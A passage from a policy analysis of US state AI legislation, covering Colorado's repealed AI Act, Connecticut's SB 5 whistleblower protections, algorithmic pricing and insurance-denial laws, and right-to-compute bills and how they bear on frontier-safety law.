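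The new duties are due to start on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended in October 2026. Weiser's department published draft rules that month and held a hearing on October 26. It promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future decisions, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Weiser is about to leave office, and Jena Griswold, who won the November election to succeed him, may enforce the law differently.

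### Present harms against cost and vagueness

Supporters of the 2024 act, including Scherer, argued that AI was already harming people, citing background checks, résumé screening and car-insurance premiums. Stanford researchers have since studied one hiring algorithm using 4 million applications to about 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, according to LexisNexis. They found that 26% of applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the algorithm's results met the legal standard for adverse impact on the applicant's group. The measure compares groups' results for each position, so it does not show that a quarter of the Black applicants lost a job to bias, and an employer might be able to justify a difference. But the findings are evidence of a widespread pattern that no single applicant could have discovered.

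Advocates can also argue that such harms are neglected because existing law relies heavily on victims noticing them. This is the strongest argument for notices and impact assessments. The attorney general's office raised a related concern in 2024, when it testified that the bill might have too few safeguards.

Critics answered that companies could not tell what the act required. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents over 300 companies, said the act's definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", without evidence of discrimination. The act's text partly supports the complaint about vagueness. It excluded spreadsheets and calculators from the high-risk category "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Every high-risk system had to meet that condition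 anyway, so the exclusion had no effect. A bank that ranked loan applicants with a spreadsheet formula would have had to work out whether the formula "infers" its outputs, as the definition of AI required. The 2026 law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

There is less evidence on cost. CBIA, Connecticut's main business lobby, called the requirements of SB 2 costly and burdensome in *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025). Small firms would plausibly have found annual assessments harder to afford than large ones, although Colorado's act exempted many small firms. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the cost of complying with the 2026 rules. Without one, the critics' claims are also hard to judge. Colorado's experience provides little evidence either, because the 2024 act never applied to anyone.

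The two arguments are compatible, because discrimination by software can be common and hard to detect even if a broad duty of care is a poor way to find it. The Stanford result suggests a narrower option of requiring large users or vendors of hiring software to calculate and report pass rates by group.

### Connecticut's SB 5

After two defeats, Maroney changed his approach. He told the Connecticut Mirror (2026) that he wanted to focus more on how people use AI than on the technology. Early in the 2026 session, he and the state's attorney general presented bills on online safety, data privacy and chatbots, with an emphasis on children and teenagers. One of them, SB 5, became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it as a set of targeted obligations rather than a single framework for high-risk AI. The law includes a plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can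 test AI without fear of enforcement. Pluribus News reported that the sandbox was a priority for Lamont, who had threatened to veto Maroney's earlier bills.

SB 5 also contains one frontier-safety provision, which protects whistleblowers employed by frontier developers. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in terms much like California's. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing such risks. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq, the act also requires anonymous reporting channels, investigations and quarterly reports to officers and directors.

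The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) finds that SB 5 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York but, unlike them, does not require a safety framework. SB 5 protects employees who know about a danger, but it gives developers no new duty to look for dangers or to tell the public what they find.

Connecticut's SB 5 seems to have carried its whistleblower provision forward. According to the hitchhiking research, a small, quiet provision should do well inside a popular bill, and SB 5 was titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety" (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis*, 2026). The same sponsor had failed twice with a more ambitious bill. But those bills failed over their rules for high-risk systems, so their defeat is weak evidence of how a whistleblower bill would have done alone. Connecticut might have passed one easily, since it would cost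 companies little.

The committee's report on SB 5 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) already justifies the provision by the danger that bad actors could use frontier models to cause catastrophic damage, and it mentions whistleblowers, so the idea was not a last-minute addition to win votes. There is also no sign that Maroney began with a full frontier law and traded most of it away.

### Did anti-discrimination bills hold back frontier safety?

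The closest thing to crowding out in Colorado happened within SB 24-205. As introduced, the bill would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training data, design choices, capabilities and limitations, mostly for the companies building on those models. It would also have required labels on synthetic content. Legislators removed both requirements. Rodriguez told the Senate that the bill had started with "a much broader scope of technologies" and that discrimination was its core.

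Colorado lost a definition of general-purpose models and some documentation duties that a later frontier bill could have built on. None of the deleted duties targeted catastrophic harm, so they were not frontier-safety provisions themselves. It is unclear whether the sponsors gave up the definition and duties because companies objected to them or to save the anti-discrimination rules.

Revising the act also took up much of the Colorado legislature's attention to AI during two regular sessions and a special one. That attention could have gone to other AI bills, but this does not prove that the revisions crowded any out. The legislature also passed a separate law on chatbots in 2026, which suggests that the long argument over discrimination had not left it unable to pass other AI bills.

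Anti-discrimination and frontier-safety bills do not obviously compete for sponsors either. Three people from California signed the working group's open letter, but Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote that state's frontier bills, did not. In Connecticut, Maroney sponsored both kinds of bill. The two years he spent on SB 2 may have delayed other work, but his experience and contacts also helped him pass SB 5.

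The stronger argument that Colorado's law harmed frontier-safety legislation concerns federal preemption. Polis was asking for a national approach in May 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53. His complaint about a patchwork applies to any state AI law, including one about catastrophic risk. Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet likewise warned that Colorado could become an island of regulation. Legislators had set out to prevent a patchwork, but when Connecticut's bill failed, Colorado's law became the leading example for critics of one.

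Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier. The objection was that such a law pushes AI systems towards ideological answers. That objection does not apply to a duty to report dangerous incidents, but a federal law overriding all state AI rules would remove such duties along with anti-discrimination rules. If Colorado's act increased support for a general override, it put frontier-safety laws at risk for a reason unrelated to them.

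How much Colorado's law increased support for federal preemption is uncertain, because the push for preemption also influenced Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's preemption efforts among the signs of a wider worry about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. Companies that dislike different rules in different states could also have complained about California's and New York's frontier laws. Colorado's law was probably not anyone's original reason for proposing preemption, but it probably made it easier to win support, especially from conservatives who object to disparate-impact rules.

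## Algorithmic pricing and insurance denials: older economic disputes in AI bills

Legislators had more success with bills about a single practice than with broad acts like Colorado's. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine, found that health care and insurance decisions got the most attention among high-risk uses of AI. Legislators were also active on pricing.

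The laws on these two subjects contain no frontier-safety provisions, so the main way they could affect frontier bills is by crowding them out.

### How software changes old disputes about prices

In 1887 Congress stopped railways from charging some customers more than others for the same service, a practice called *price discrimination*. In 1890 it addressed a different complaint, *collusion*, by banning agreements to fix prices, which remove competition between sellers.

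Antitrust law prohibits agreements to fix prices, and similar prices alone don't prove an agreement. Three landlords who agree to raise rents by 8% are breaking the law, but they usually aren't if each of them reads the others' advertisements and follows their increases. Rent-setting software falls between these cases. Each landlord gives a software company private data about leases and empty flats, and the company recommends a rent. The landlords may never have spoken, but the effect on tenants could be much the same as if they had agreed on rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known of these companies, on roughly this theory in 2024. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

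Price discrimination is harder to judge because it can help poorer customers. Suppose an item costs a shop $2, Ann would pay up to $10 for it, and Ben would pay up to $4. If the shop must choose one price, it earns most by charging $10, and Ben goes without. With personal prices, it sells to both. But if Ben would pay up to $8, the shop's best single price is $8, and both of them buy. Personal prices would then cost Ann $2 more and help only the shop.

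Shops used to have trouble telling customers apart, but purchase histories and browsing data make it much easier. King & Spalding's *Federal and State Lawmakers Take Aim at Surveillance Pricing Practices* traces several state bills to findings that the Federal Trade Commission published in January 2025. In one example, a new parent might see higher prices for baby formula.

### What the pricing laws require

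Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted 10 bills in eight states in 2024 and 51 bills in 24 states by July 2025. The bills covered algorithmic price-fixing, *surveillance pricing* (personal prices based on a customer's data) and *dynamic pricing* (normally, prices that change with conditions such as demand). By April 2026, more than 60 bills were pending, according to *Surveillance Pricing* (2026). The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of bill, so they show the growth only roughly.

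| Law | Who must comply | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure act (2025) | Businesses that set prices using a customer's personal data | Display a notice with the price |
| New York rent-software law (2025) | Landlords and software companies | No setting rents with software that coordinates between landlords |
| California AB 325 (2025) | Businesses that share a pricing method based on competitors' data | No using it in an agreement that restrains trade, and no coercing others to adopt its prices |
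| Maryland HB 895 (2026) | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, and delivery services | No higher personal prices, unless the customer consents or another exception applies |

New York enacted its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act as part of the 2025 state budget. The required notice reads, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." It doesn't show customers whether they are paying more or less than anyone else. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Retail groups sued, arguing that the notice forced shops to criticise their own pricing, but a federal judge dismissed the case (MultiState, *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, 2025). The retailers have appealed.

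California's AB 325 amended the state's main antitrust law, which dates from 1907, to cover any "common pricing algorithm". The bill defines this as any methodology, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It also makes antitrust lawsuits easier to start, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that defendants acted independently. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, cites an expert's warning that the definition could let the state "accidentally regulate effectively all market transactions".

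Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, and the state's legislative leaders proposed HB 895 in January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. Moore argued in The Washington Times (2026) that two people in the same shop could pick up the same item and pay different prices. The act calls this "dynamic pricing", but the definition quoted in DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) covers only prices specific to a consumer. It would not cover a shop that charges everyone more for ice cream on a hot day, though most people would call that dynamic pricing.

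Maryland's law may also be easy to avoid. In its *Statement on the signing of Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), Consumer Reports said industry-backed changes had left too many loopholes and weak enforcement. Discounts complicate any law of this kind. A shop that wants to charge Ann $6 and Ben $4 can list the item at $4 and raise Ann's price, or list it at $6 and send Ben a $2 coupon. A ban that exempts coupons stops only the first method. But legislators have a strong reason to exempt coupons, because earlier bills in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois failed after lobbyists argued that the bills would end personal discounts and loyalty schemes.

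More governments have acted since. New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July 2026 and froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Seattle adopted a ban in October, and New York City's council approved one 44 to 5 in November. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that the city's bill allows genuine discounts, including loyalty programmes and student prices.

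### Doctors against prior authorization

*Prior authorization* is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care that isn't medically necessary, which helps keep premiums down. Doctors complain that it delays treatment and takes up their time.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wrote a model bill on insurance denials long before chatbots were widely used. Its *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act* (2014) allows only a physician to deny coverage on grounds of medical necessity. The physician must be licensed in the patient's state, have experience with the condition, and belong to the same specialty as the doctors who usually treat it. The AMA updated the text in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it still has no clause on AI. In January 2024 the AMA's president counted more than 70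 prior-authorization bills in 28 states, and said 17 other states had already passed reforms, many based on AMA models (Becker's Hospital Review's *Flurry of prior authorization reform bills introduced at state level, AMA says*).

AI became part of the campaign in 2023. That March, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The claims were for payment after treatment, but they raised the same worry about automated refusals. In June the AMA called for closer oversight of insurers' AI and for a person to examine the patient's records before any denial (Healio, 2023).

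### Where the wording came from

California passed the first of the resulting state laws in 2024. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 1120, and the California Medical Association was its sponsor, California's term for an outside group that backs a bill from the start. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars an insurer's "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances.

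Most of that rule already existed in an earlier subsection of the same statute, which bars any "individual" other than such a professional from denying care for medical reasons. An insurer might have argued that software is not an individual, and SB 1120 rules out that argument.

The medical association may have wanted more than it got. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), a staff analysis, includes a letter in which insurers object to requiring that the reviewer come from the same or a similar specialty as the doctor requesting treatment. That requirement closely resembles the AMA's 2014 model, has nothing to do with AI, and is missing from the final law. The AMA continued to ask for it in a policy brief on AI (AMA, 2024), which says the reviewer should share the specialty of "the physician who typically manages the medical condition or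 disease", the same words as in its older model.

The clauses about the software itself are newer. SB 1120 requires tools to use the patient's own records and be open to inspection, and it bars them from relying solely on group data. The medical association said these safeguards followed federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older people.

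The advocacy group Public Citizen offers legislators an undated *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Coverage* that repeats much of California's SB 1120 nearly word for word. Public Citizen probably copied the California bill, because the model law contains phrases that legislators added to SB 1120 in or after July 2024.

Alabama's law also closely resembles California's SB 1120, and someone in Alabama probably worked from California's text or a copy of it. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) shares a run of 17 words with SB 1120, in a clause requiring that AI be "fairly and equitably applied, including in accordance with any applicable regulations". *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the Alabama law as largely mirroring the federal guidance, which could explain why the two states'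 rules are similar. However, the shared clause is unlikely to have come from that guidance, because it goes on to mention federal guidance.

| | AMA model bill (2014) | California SB 1120 (2024) | Alabama SB 63 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may deny care | Physician in the same specialty | Physician or other competent professional | Physician or other competent professional |
| Group data | No rule | Software may not rely on it alone | AI may not rely on it |
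| Checks on the software | None | Open to inspection by regulators | Insurer certifies compliance each year |

Alabama's version is easier to satisfy. An insurer can comply with an attestation based on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and its software suppliers. Fines apply to repeat violations that amount to a general business practice and are capped at $5,000, although the state can also suspend or revoke an insurer's licence.

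### How far the insurance rules have spread

Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed 57 entries in 26 states by October 2025, some refiled versions of the same bill. Five had become law: California's and four from 2025, in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. At least nine states enacted laws on insurers' AI in 2026, based on the combined lists from Silverboard and her colleagues and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

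Law firms and newspapers often summarise all of these as bans on denial by AI alone, but they differ in how much they ask of the human:

- Nebraska and Iowa forbid insurers to use AI as the *sole basis* for a denial. A reviewer who usually accepts the software's advice might comply.
- Utah requires the reviewer to use *independent medical judgment*, which makes routine approval of the software's advice harder to defend.
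- Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", but allows them for administrative work and fraud detection.

Illinois and Indiana also restrict *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. The dispute is about doctors' pay as much as patients' access to care. Indiana's law also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims that nobody has reviewed.

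### Are these relabelled agendas?

The insurance bills meet the three tests more clearly than any other case so far. Doctors' groups had the goal and the coalition well before 2023, and a rule that a doctor must make each denial would work just as well if a clerk using a checklist had been making them. Arizona provides unusually direct evidence that the remedy, at least in that state, did not need to refer to AI. The first version of its HB 2175 stated that AI "may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization". Legislators then removed the references to AI, according to the *State Legislative Update* (2025) from AMCP, an association of managed-care pharmacists. The law still requires a medical director to review each denial personally.

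The clauses on group data and inspection apply only where software is used, so SB 1120 combines an old rule about doctors with a newer one about tools.

The pricing laws are more mixed. California's AB 325 comes close to meeting all three tests. Its goal is over a century old, and its definition of a pricing algorithm would cover a paper formula shared by competitors. New York's notice requirement applies only when an algorithm sets prices using personal data. Maryland's ban applies to personalised prices, whatever technology sets them, and New Jersey's freeze covers electronic shelf labels, which do not need AI. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* (2026) observes that the subject has been "pulled into the larger AI debate" regardless of the technology. The coalition is also partly new, since privacy groups have joined the older consumer and tenant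 organisations.

Sponsors can answer that automation changes the scale of a practice enough to justify a new rule. By ProPublica's figures, Cigna's doctors rejected 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each, which comes to about 100 hours of their time. At ten minutes each, the same rejections would take 50,000 hours. An insurer that had to pay for those hours would have a reason to reject fewer claims, so the slowness of human review used to protect patients even though no law required it. Pricing software can likewise assess millions of shoppers without their noticing, while a shopkeeper can assess only a few customers a day.

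This is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't justify every remedy. Cigna's doctors did sign the rejections, so requiring a doctor's decision would not by itself have slowed them down. The evidence that AI has increased denials is also thin. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* cites an AMA survey in which 74% of physicians said denials had risen over five years and 60% were concerned that AI might raise them further. Neither figure shows that AI has increased denials. Insurers told the California committee that they had used automated tools for years under professional supervision.

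### Did these bills compete with frontier bills?

The clearest overlap was in California's Assembly privacy committee, which heard SB 1120 on July 2, 2024, two weeks after it heard SB 1047, a frontier-safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. But SB 1120 took up little of the members' time. The committee's staff had proposed it for the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that members can pass without debate, and the vote was 11 to 0 (FastDemocracy's *Health care coverage* (2024)). The bill did take staff time, since their analysis runs to ten pages. Competition for hearings cannot explain SB 1047's defeat, because the bill passed the legislature that year and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

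The staff analysis of SB 1120 lists two related bills, one on automated decisions and one on AI messages to patients. It does not mention SB 1047, which suggests that the staff saw insurance denials and catastrophic risk as separate subjects. SB 1120 and SB 1047 also had different sponsors. Nearly all of SB 1120's registered supporters were medical or health-industry groups, and Oakland Privacy was the only one with a general interest in technology policy.

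Elsewhere the overlap is smaller. Alabama's SB 63 went to the Senate's health committee, and the Alabama Legislature's *House Insurance Reported Substitute for SB63* (2026) shows that the House sent it to its insurance committee. Neither committee is an obvious place for a frontier bill. In Maryland, Moore and the legislature's leaders made surveillance pricing a priority, so the scarce resource was probably political leadership. That would have crowded out a frontier bill only if one had been waiting for their support.

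States that passed frontier laws also had time to legislate on these subjects. California enacted AB 325 and SB 53 in the same year. New York's legislature passed its pricing-notice requirement, its rent-software law and its frontier bill in 2025, and Illinois passed a frontier law and its downcoding law in 2026. However, these are large states with well-staffed legislatures, so their record is weak evidence about states with short sessions and few staff.

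Pricing and insurance laws could more plausibly affect frontier-safety law through federal preemption. R Street criticises pricing laws and frontier laws in the same article and asks Congress to deal with the whole patchwork, so each new pricing law gives opponents of state regulation another example. Insurance laws are better protected from preemption than either. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally does not override state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) relied on that act in its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). A general federal ban on state AI laws could therefore remove frontier-safety duties but leave many of the insurance rules in force. This gives doctors' groups and insurance legislators less reason to help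 oppose such a ban.

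## Right-to-compute bills: deregulation written as AI policy

Opponents of regulation also present old goals as AI policy. Since 2025, free-market groups have promoted *right-to-compute* laws, under which a government needs an unusually strong reason to restrict what people lawfully do with computers, software or AI models. Montana enacted the first in April 2025. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), an ALEC guide for legislators, credits Montana's law with helping to inspire ALEC's model bill.

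### An older campaign against regulators

The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. Property-rights campaigners have relied on this principle for decades, mostly against environmental and land-use rules. Montana's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) is in a chapter of the Montana Code Annotated that deals with the same concern, titled "State agency actions affecting private property".

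Critics of regulation have also wanted judges to review rules more strictly. Courts normally uphold an economic regulation if the government could have had any rational reason for it, so the government nearly always wins. When a law restricts a fundamental right such as free speech, courts often apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more than necessary. Many laws fail this test, so people who want less regulation of computing would gain a lot if courts treated computing as a fundamental right.

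A company may find a temporary waiver from an existing rule easier to get than a repeal. ALEC has a model bill for regulatory sandboxes, which grant such waivers, in any industry, and it now offers a version for AI.

Montana's law also built on a more recent one, the state's 2023 "right to mine" law, which protected cryptocurrency mining, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, complained of "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and wanted people to notice that Montana had gone the other way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supports these laws but did not help write Montana's, said in the institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had spent 34 years arguing for a "freedom to innovate."

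### The model bill, clause by clause

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* opens with five statements of purpose. One acknowledges that technology leaders worry some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

Section 2 declares that the property rights in a state's constitution already include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Section 3 requires government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

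Suppose a town bans large server buildings because one of them is noisy. The bill lists preventing a nuisance from a data centre as a compelling interest, so the town has a good enough reason to act. But a noise limit at the property line would solve the problem and leave the servers running. The ban is therefore neither necessary nor narrowly tailored, and it should fail.

Section 3 is ambiguous. It covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This clause could mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. On the second reading, the act would add much less, because a state constitution already protects property and expression.

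Section 4 leaves federal law alone. The definitions in Section 5 do much of the work:

- A **compelling government interest** is one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The examples are risk-management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. The list is open-ended.
- **Computational resources** are any tools that help to compute, store or transmit information, "whether digital, analog, existing, or some other form".
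- **Government actions** include laws, permits, tests and conditions that restrict the common or intended use of these tools.
- A **government entity** is any branch or unit of state or local government.

The remaining sections protect intellectual property, keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it, and require the state to place the act among its laws on regulatory takings.

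No section explains who can sue or what a court should do about a violation. Supporters seem to disagree about how much this matters. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) describes New Hampshire's version as giving innovators a way to seek redress. Chinault, who works for the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies, suggested in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* adding a section on how people could dispute a violation.

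The model bill meets all three criteria for relabelling. Its goal and much of its coalition predate the current wave of AI bills, and its remedy is not specific to AI, since its definition of computational resources is broad enough to include a slide rule. But its sponsors were also responding to the many new limits on AI and data centres that states had begun to consider.

### Montana's duty for AI that controls infrastructure

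Montana's law and ALEC's model are nearly identical, but Montana's contains a safety duty that the model lacks. Under Section 4 of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), a company that lets a "critical artificial intelligence system" control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must develop a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised standard, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan the company has already prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty.

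This requires very little. A refinery that lets software adjust its pressure valves does not have to write the policy until the software is running, and even then the law sets no deadline. The refinery does not have to publish the policy or send it to anyone, and the law contains no penalty for failing to write one.

The duty may not even apply to the refinery. Montana defines critical AI as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but it never defines that term. Colorado's 2024 act used the same phrase to mean decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and the like. Opening a valve is not that kind of decision, although a court would probably try to read the clause so that it has some effect. Montana's law also excludes software that communicates in natural language if an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. A power company that relied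 on a general-purpose language model could try to use that exception.

The definition of a facility comes from a trespass law, *82-1-601. Definitions* (2023), in the state code's title on minerals, oil and gas. A site can qualify by being completely fenced, which is relevant to trespass but not to the risks of its software.

The original bill was clearly stronger. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that it required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that replaced this requirement with a policy, according to the draft in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). There is no sign of what, if anything, he got in return.

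The remaining duty is a safety provision, but it does not address frontier safety. It applies to companies that run infrastructure, not to developers of frontier models, and it would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. It became law as part of a deregulatory bill, so in a loose sense the bill helped it pass. But the duty was in the bill from the start, and there is no evidence that Montana had rejected a similar duty as a standalone measure.

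The safety clause may instead have made the deregulatory bill easier to defend. The State Policy Network's *Right to Compute explained* defends the leading laws by arguing that they pair broad protection for computing with "focused requirements" for critical infrastructure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, even summarises Montana's act as "establishing safety requirements" for such infrastructure. ALEC's model bill keeps only the statement that requiring a risk policy is a compelling interest, so a state that enacts it could impose that requirement later but would not yet have done so.

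### Four states that followed

South Carolina's and Ohio's bills both include the infrastructure duty, which they appear to have taken from Montana's text rather than ALEC's. Montana's law misnumbers the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200." The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025) repeats the mistake word for word, and the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* has the same wrong number. ALEC's model does not mention the standard.

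Ohio's sponsors made more changes. The duty in their bill covers most AI that controls critical infrastructure, with no exception for language models, and the policy must conform to a recognised framework instead of merely considering it. But the right to compute restricts only state agencies and local governments, and the bill expressly excludes the General Assembly from its definition of an agency.

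| State | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Signed in April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House in March 2026; went to interim study after reaching the Senate, and did not become law |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Left a House committee in June 2026; no House vote by August |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Still in its first committee in June 2026 |
| South Dakota | A bill that R Street listed as under consideration | Not enacted in the 2026 regular session |

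Of the right-to-compute bills that did not become law, New Hampshire's HB 1124 came closest. The House committee backed it 15–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, then urged senators to approve it. The Senate voted on May 14 to send the bill to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

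Ohio's bill lapses unless both chambers pass it by the end of December 2026. South Carolina's two-year session is also ending, so supporters there will have to refile their bill.

South Dakota moved towards more regulation of computing in March 2026, when it enacted a data-centre law that grew out of a "Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens". The committee version barred the state from overruling local data-centre ordinances, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives* (2026). Critics warn that a right to compute could do roughly the opposite and mostly benefit large corporations by limiting what state and local governments can regulate, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket*. Chinault argues that restrictions hurt small firms, students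 and researchers first, because they are least able to handle permits.

### Would a duty to publish a safety framework survive?

Suppose Montana copied the requirement in California's SB 53 that developers publish and follow a safety framework, with the same revenue and compute thresholds, and a developer sued, citing the right to compute.

The state would first argue that the test does not apply, because publishing a document does not stop anyone from training or running a model. The developer could answer that the act covers any "condition" on the use of computing, and that having to follow the framework is one. It could add that forced publication burdens its freedom of expression. Retailers made a similar argument against New York's pricing notice, and a federal judge dismissed their case.

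If the test does apply, the state should be able to show a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is not on the act's list of such interests, but the list is open-ended and it is hard to think of a more important interest. Necessity would be harder to show, because the catastrophe has not happened. Chinault wrote that New Hampshire's bill would require the state to justify restrictions by "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". If a Montana court read "demonstrably necessary" that way, the state might lose however serious the danger was. The state would reply that the act only requires proof that the rule is necessary, which it could try to give before anyone has died by offering test results that show what current models can do.

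The state has a good case that the duty is narrowly tailored. The duty covers only a few rich companies, lets them choose their own safeguards, and bans nothing. The developer's best answer is that filing the framework confidentially with a state office would be less of a burden, but then outside researchers could not check the framework or notice when the company weakened it. The developer might also object that a compute threshold measures a model's size rather than its danger. Chinault says New Hampshire's bill would prevent bans based solely on scale, but a publication duty is not a ban.

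The outcome may depend more on who made the rule. Montana's right to compute is an ordinary statute, and a legislature generally cannot use a statute to stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting law. The legislature stated in the act that the right already exists in Montana's constitution, but courts decide what the constitution means. New Hampshire also considered a constitutional amendment, which would have been much harder for later legislators to override.

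A publication duty passed by the legislature would therefore probably survive, but the same duty would be at more risk if an agency or a city adopted it under general powers. An agency rule that capped training compute, or required developers to get a licence before releasing a model, would be at much greater risk, because it would directly restrict the use of computers and the state would have to explain why a lighter rule would not work. Even if the state won every case, the prospect of a lawsuit could make a cautious agency choose a weaker rule.

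### ALEC's other AI bills and the case for existing law

Morabito presents the right to compute as one of seven model policies on AI. The others are less sweeping:

- The *Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* forbids taxes that single out AI, including taxes on the computing power used to train it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted it, and ALEC's members adopted it in July 2025, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).
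- The *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act* takes the same approach as the rival bill of that name in Colorado's 2025 special session, confirming that existing bans on discrimination cover AI.
- Two bills extend criminal laws to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to intimate deepfakes that people share without consent.
- The *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* creates an advisory office that can grant companies temporary relief from state rules. Utah set up a similar office in 2024.
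- A 2023 resolution supports free-market solutions and the enforcement of existing laws.

ALEC supports some new rules, such as the deepfake bills, but it generally wants legislators to use or update existing laws before writing new ones for AI. Laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products predate AI, and they still apply when a company uses new software. Morabito quotes Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that "novel tools are not exempt from existing rules". R Street adds that the Democratic attorneys general of Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey have published surveys of the laws they can already use.

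This argument is good when the victim can discover the harm and the defendant can pay for it. It is weaker for hidden discrimination by software and weakest for catastrophes. A developer worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose at most $2 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Existing law also rarely makes developers look for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

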